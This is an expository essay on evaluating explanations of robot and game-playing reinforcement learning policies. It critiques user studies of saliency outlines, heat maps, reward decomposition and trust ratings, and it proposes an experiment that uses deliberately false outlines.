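To score a ranking, de Heuvel and colleagues compared it with the order of the object scores using Kendall's tau. This measure looks at every pair of objects and checks whether the participant put the two in the correct order:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the correct order, $D$ is the number in the wrong order, and $n$ is the number of objects. Five objects make ten pairs. If the correct order is box, chair, stool, plant, shelf and a participant answers chair, box, stool, shelf, plant, two pairs are in the wrong order and eight are in the correct order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0, which corresponds to five of the ten pairs being correct.

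Participants averaged 0.42 without the outlines and 0.52 with them. Ignoring ties, they got about 7.1 of the ten pairs in a scene right without outlines and 7.6 with them. The improvement was statistically clear (p < 0.001) but small compared with participants' lead over random guessing, which was already about two pairs without outlines. De Heuvel and colleagues suggest that participants ranked objects higher if they were close to the robot, in front of it or visibly affecting its path. The lidar rays had no clear effect on the rankings.

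The outlines helped less than they could have, since anybody who answered by thickness alone would have got nearly every pair right. De Heuvel and colleagues point out that some outlines were too similar to tell apart, and that hidden objects could tie with a score of zero. Participants also had only a second to study the final outlines. When asked about their strategy, many described combining the thickness with an object's size, its distance from the robot's path or the danger of a collision.

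### Feeling informed

After each condition, participants answered eight questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Six asked how well participants could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was doing with its information. The average of these six, a measure of awareness, was 4.6 with no display, 5.5 with the outlines or the rays alone, and 5.6 with both.

The rays alone therefore made people feel as well informed as the outlines did, although only the outlines improved their rankings. The rays may have taught people something that the ranking task didn't measure, such as how far the robot can sense. But people may also give higher ratings to any display that shows something extra, and the study can't rule this out because it had no meaningless display for comparison.

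Another question concerned trust calibration, or how well a person's trust matches what the robot can do. Ratings were somewhat higher with a display, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Finally, participants rated how plausible the displayed information was. The rays clearly raised this rating, while the effect of the outlines was not significant. De Heuvel and colleagues suspect that the rays seemed more plausible because they relate directly to what the robot perceives.

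At the end, participants described the rules they thought the robot followed when choosing a path. They often mentioned avoiding collisions, taking short and direct routes, treating objects differently depending on their distance, and moving smoothly. These rules closely match the penalties used in the robot's training, but people could guess the same rules for almost any well-behaved robot. Participants also answered only once, after seeing all four conditions, so we can't tell from their answers whether they learned anything from the outlines.

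### An answer key taken from the display

The main weakness of the ranking task is that the outlines and the correct answers came from the same scores. Suppose a programming error gave every object its neighbour's score. The outlines would be wrong, but so would the answer key, and participants who followed the outlines would still do better. The task shows that people can read the outlines, which is useful to know about a display, but it doesn't test whether they know more about the policy.

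De Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement was to be expected because the outlines convey the scores, but still describe the result as better objective understanding. They also call the ranking a proxy task, a stand-in for the activity an explanation is supposed to help with. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn against relying on such tasks, or on people's own ratings, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

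The answer key could also make good answers count as wrong, because it covers only forward speed. A participant who ranked a cabinet first because the robot swerved around it would lose points if the cabinet had hardly affected the speed. The tau of 0.42 may therefore underestimate how much people know about the robot.

A program could produce a better answer key by removing each of the five objects in turn in the simulator and ranking them by how much their removal changes the robot's path and speed. If de Heuvel and colleagues still have the scenes, they could rescore their participants' rankings against this key without repeating the experiment. The new scores would show whether the outlines helped people judge the objects' actual influence more accurately.

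Participants also never had to predict what the robot would do, although the set-up was well suited to it. The robot stopped after three seconds, so the experimenter could have asked where it would go next and then let it continue. In the questionnaire, participants only reported whether they felt able to predict it. Such self-reports are common in robotics. For example, *In View or Out of View?* (2026) measures predictability by how strongly people agree with the statement "I could predict what the robot would do next".

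### Predicting Pac-Man

Some earlier studies did test whether people could predict what a game-playing network would do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) used the object saliency maps described earlier, which score each object by painting it out. They showed 40 people short clips of a network playing Ms. Pacman, stopped each clip just before an important move, and asked them to predict the move. Half the participants saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same three moments.

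The group with the maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 20 people in each group and the spread that Iyer and colleagues report, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to +9 percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The maps were also at a disadvantage because they didn't clearly show the maze walls or what each object was, so participants lost some information while gaining the scores. A third group with both screenshots and maps would have shown more directly what the scores add.

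The averages hide large differences between clips. In one clip, the player could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted it would go for the cherry, as a person probably would. In the map group, 60% predicted it would continue down, which is what it did. The map group also predicted better in one other clip, while the screenshot group did better in a third. Object scores may help most when a network does something that people wouldn't do. But Iyer and colleagues compared ten clips, so this explanation needs testing on clips chosen in advance.

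In a matching task, participants also judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. Half of the maps came from another clip, in which the player was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so a short practice session may not be enough for people to learn to read such maps.

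Heat maps have had similarly modest results with image classifiers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that heat maps helped people notice some of the image features that a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting the network's output for new images.

### Detecting a planted shortcut

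Another way to get an independent answer key is to build a known flaw into the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained a network to copy an expert at Breakout, a brick-breaking game, and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. A second network was given random pixels in the same place, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both played well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

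They then showed 31 students videos of both networks, first without heat maps and then with them. The maps marked the places where blurring the image changed the network's output. Before seeing the maps, 11 students correctly chose the second network as the one with the more robust strategy, and 18 did so afterwards. The number who chose the cheating network fell from 15 to 8. With the maps, 21 students also recognised that the cheating network relied mainly on the extra pixels.

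This result is better evidence than the rankings in virtual reality, because the correct answer came from how Greydanus and colleagues trained the networks and didn't depend on the maps. But all the students saw the videos without maps first, so some may have changed their minds just because they watched the networks a second time. And 13 of the 31 still didn't choose the right network, although the flaw was unusually easy to see. If a robot used the edge of a table to find its target, the flaw would be harder to notice, because it's reasonable for a robot to respond to the table.

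### Where a network looks and what it expects

Heat maps show which inputs matter, but they don't show what a network expects to gain from an action. Reward decomposition does show this. It divides the network's estimate of future reward into parts:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action, and $Q_c$ is the expected reward of type $c$, such as points for destroying an enemy or a penalty for harming a friend. A display can show one bar per reward type for each action. For the lidar robot, the bars could separate the expected penalty for a collision from the expected penalty for losing time, which attribution scores can't do. But the network has to learn the separate estimates during training, so you can't simply add the bars to a finished policy.

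Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of explanation in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They had 124 participants with no background in AI watch a network play a simple strategy game in which it always had to attack one of four objects. One group saw heat maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. To make the heat maps, a program changed a meaningful property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering the object's health by 30%, and recorded how the expected reward changed.

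At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack before seeing what the network did and the explanation for it, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, they described how the network made its decisions.

The group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Across all participants, the benefit of the reward bars was statistically significant, but the benefit of the heat maps was not (p = 0.086). The bars also showed that the network wrongly predicted penalties for harming friends when the robot was attacking an enemy, because the robot had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

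The predictions showed no such advantage. The most accurate group varied from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with neither display was the most accurate and the group with both was the least. People who saw both also took much longer, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Some tried to take every map and bar into account when a simple rule, such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health", would have given the right answer.

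So the people who could best describe the network weren't better at predicting what it would do. One possible reason is that people can know which factors matter without knowing how they combine in a particular case. Someone may know that the lidar robot weighs the box against the time it would lose, and still not know which side it will pass on.

### High ratings for explanations that don't work

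People's own ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained networks to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the networks' decisions and asked which goal each network was pursuing:

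| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the network's behaviour in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards that the network expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Heat map | 22.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

People shown the heat maps did no better than guessing. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, the network whose goal was to lose a life was most often mistaken for one whose goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect a network to look at the same things they would look at when pursuing a goal. If it doesn't, a correct heat map points them to the wrong goal.

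Participants were often overconfident. For all four kinds of explanation, their ratings of how well they understood the explanation and how easy it was to identify the goals did not correlate with how often they were right. With the descriptions of the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. This makes it hard to conclude much from the higher awareness ratings for the outlines and rays in virtual reality.

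This is a hard test for heat maps, because a map of one moment contains little information about a long-term goal. A map might still help people predict the next move. But people who ask why a robot slowed down often want to know what it is trying to do, so the poor result matters for robots too.

### Trust in a shared robot arm

A display can change how people work with a robot even if it hardly changes their trust. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while a program helps. The program guesses which object the person wants and mixes its own movement with hers:

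$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_r$ is the program's, and $\alpha$ rises with the program's confidence in its guess. If the guess is wrong, the arm pulls towards the wrong object and the person has to work against it.

Belsare and colleagues tested four ways of communicating the guess. One drew a box around the most likely object on a screen, and another drew boxes around all the candidates and added confidence scores. The other two gave the same information in speech. The 25 participants placed groceries on shelves and sorted rubbish into recycling bins, with and without this information.

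All four displays significantly increased the share of time that the program's guess matched the person's goal, and reduced how often the guess changed. The program was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people moved the joystick. The average trust rating rose significantly in only one of eight comparisons, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, when participants saw a single box in the more cluttered sorting task. Showing all the candidates with their confidence scores didn't clearly raise trust in either task.

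These displays are easier to check than object outlines. The person knows what she wants to pick up, so she notices at once if the box is around the wrong object. A bystander who sees an outline around a coat stand can't check whether the coat stand influenced the robot.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) also found that better predictions don't always come with more trust. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, 210 people watched videos of a four-legged robot and chose its next action from six options. Without any signal, they were right about 14% of the time. When the robot leaned or gestured in the direction it was about to go, accuracy rose to about 44%, but their confidence fell from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7. Written announcements such as "turning left" raised accuracy to about 88%. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between any of the signals. If people only need to predict what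 the robot will do, an announcement may serve them better than an explanation of why it does it.

These trust ratings don't measure whether the trust was appropriate. A higher average isn't necessarily an improvement, because an explanation that makes people trust an unreliable robot more is harmful. Researchers could test for appropriate trust by giving participants a stop button and showing them 20 runs, ten of which would end in a collision unless stopped. A participant who stops nine of the ten dangerous runs and one of the ten safe ones has well-placed trust, while one who never presses the button trusts the robot completely and misses every collision.

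### A test with deliberately false outlines

The virtual room would suit a stronger experiment, in which people first learn from the outlines and then predict what the robot will do in new scenes without the outlines. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend such prediction tasks because ratings only measure people's opinions. They also point out that the behavior may be too easy to guess. If the robot brakes for whatever is closest, people will predict it well with or without an explanation.

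The robot should therefore have a habit that people wouldn't expect. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) replaced mud with yellow squares and recharging stations with green hexagons, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud. For the lidar robot, one could penalize collisions on the left more heavily during training, so that it learns to brake earlier for obstacles on its left. The experimenter would confirm the habit by comparing the robot's speed in pairs of mirror-image scenes. She would also check that the object scores reflect this habit, since otherwise even the "true" outlines would be misleading.

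Three groups would then watch the robot drive through the same practice scenes. One would see the true outlines, one false outlines and one no outlines. To make the false outlines, a program could flip each scene from left to right, compute the object scores in the flipped scene and assign them to the same objects in the original. These outlines would be correct for a robot with the opposite habit. They would look as orderly as the true ones, so participants couldn't dismiss them as noise.

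In the test, all three groups would see new scenes without outlines. One question might show a box on the left and an identical box on the right and ask which one the experimenter should remove to make the robot go faster. The correct answer would come from running the policy without each box. The accuracy of the three groups would then distinguish between several explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
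|---|---|
| True outlines best, false outlines worst | People learn from the outlines and believe them even when they are false |
| Both kinds of outline equally better than none | Outlines make people watch more carefully, but their content doesn't matter |
| True outlines no better than none, false outlines worse | People work out the habit by watching, and false outlines mislead them |
| No difference | The outlines don't affect what people learn about the policy |

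The groups would have to be larger than those in most of the studies above. In the Pac-Man experiment, accuracy varied by about 12 percentage points from person to person. With a similar spread, an experiment would need about 23 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between groups, and about 90 per group for a five-point difference.

Participants should also fill in the original study's awareness questionnaire. If people with false outlines feel as well informed as people with true ones, a high rating is not evidence that an explanation is true. A final round with the stop button would show whether false outlines also lead people to trust the robot at the wrong moments, for instance when it is heading too fast towards a box on its right.
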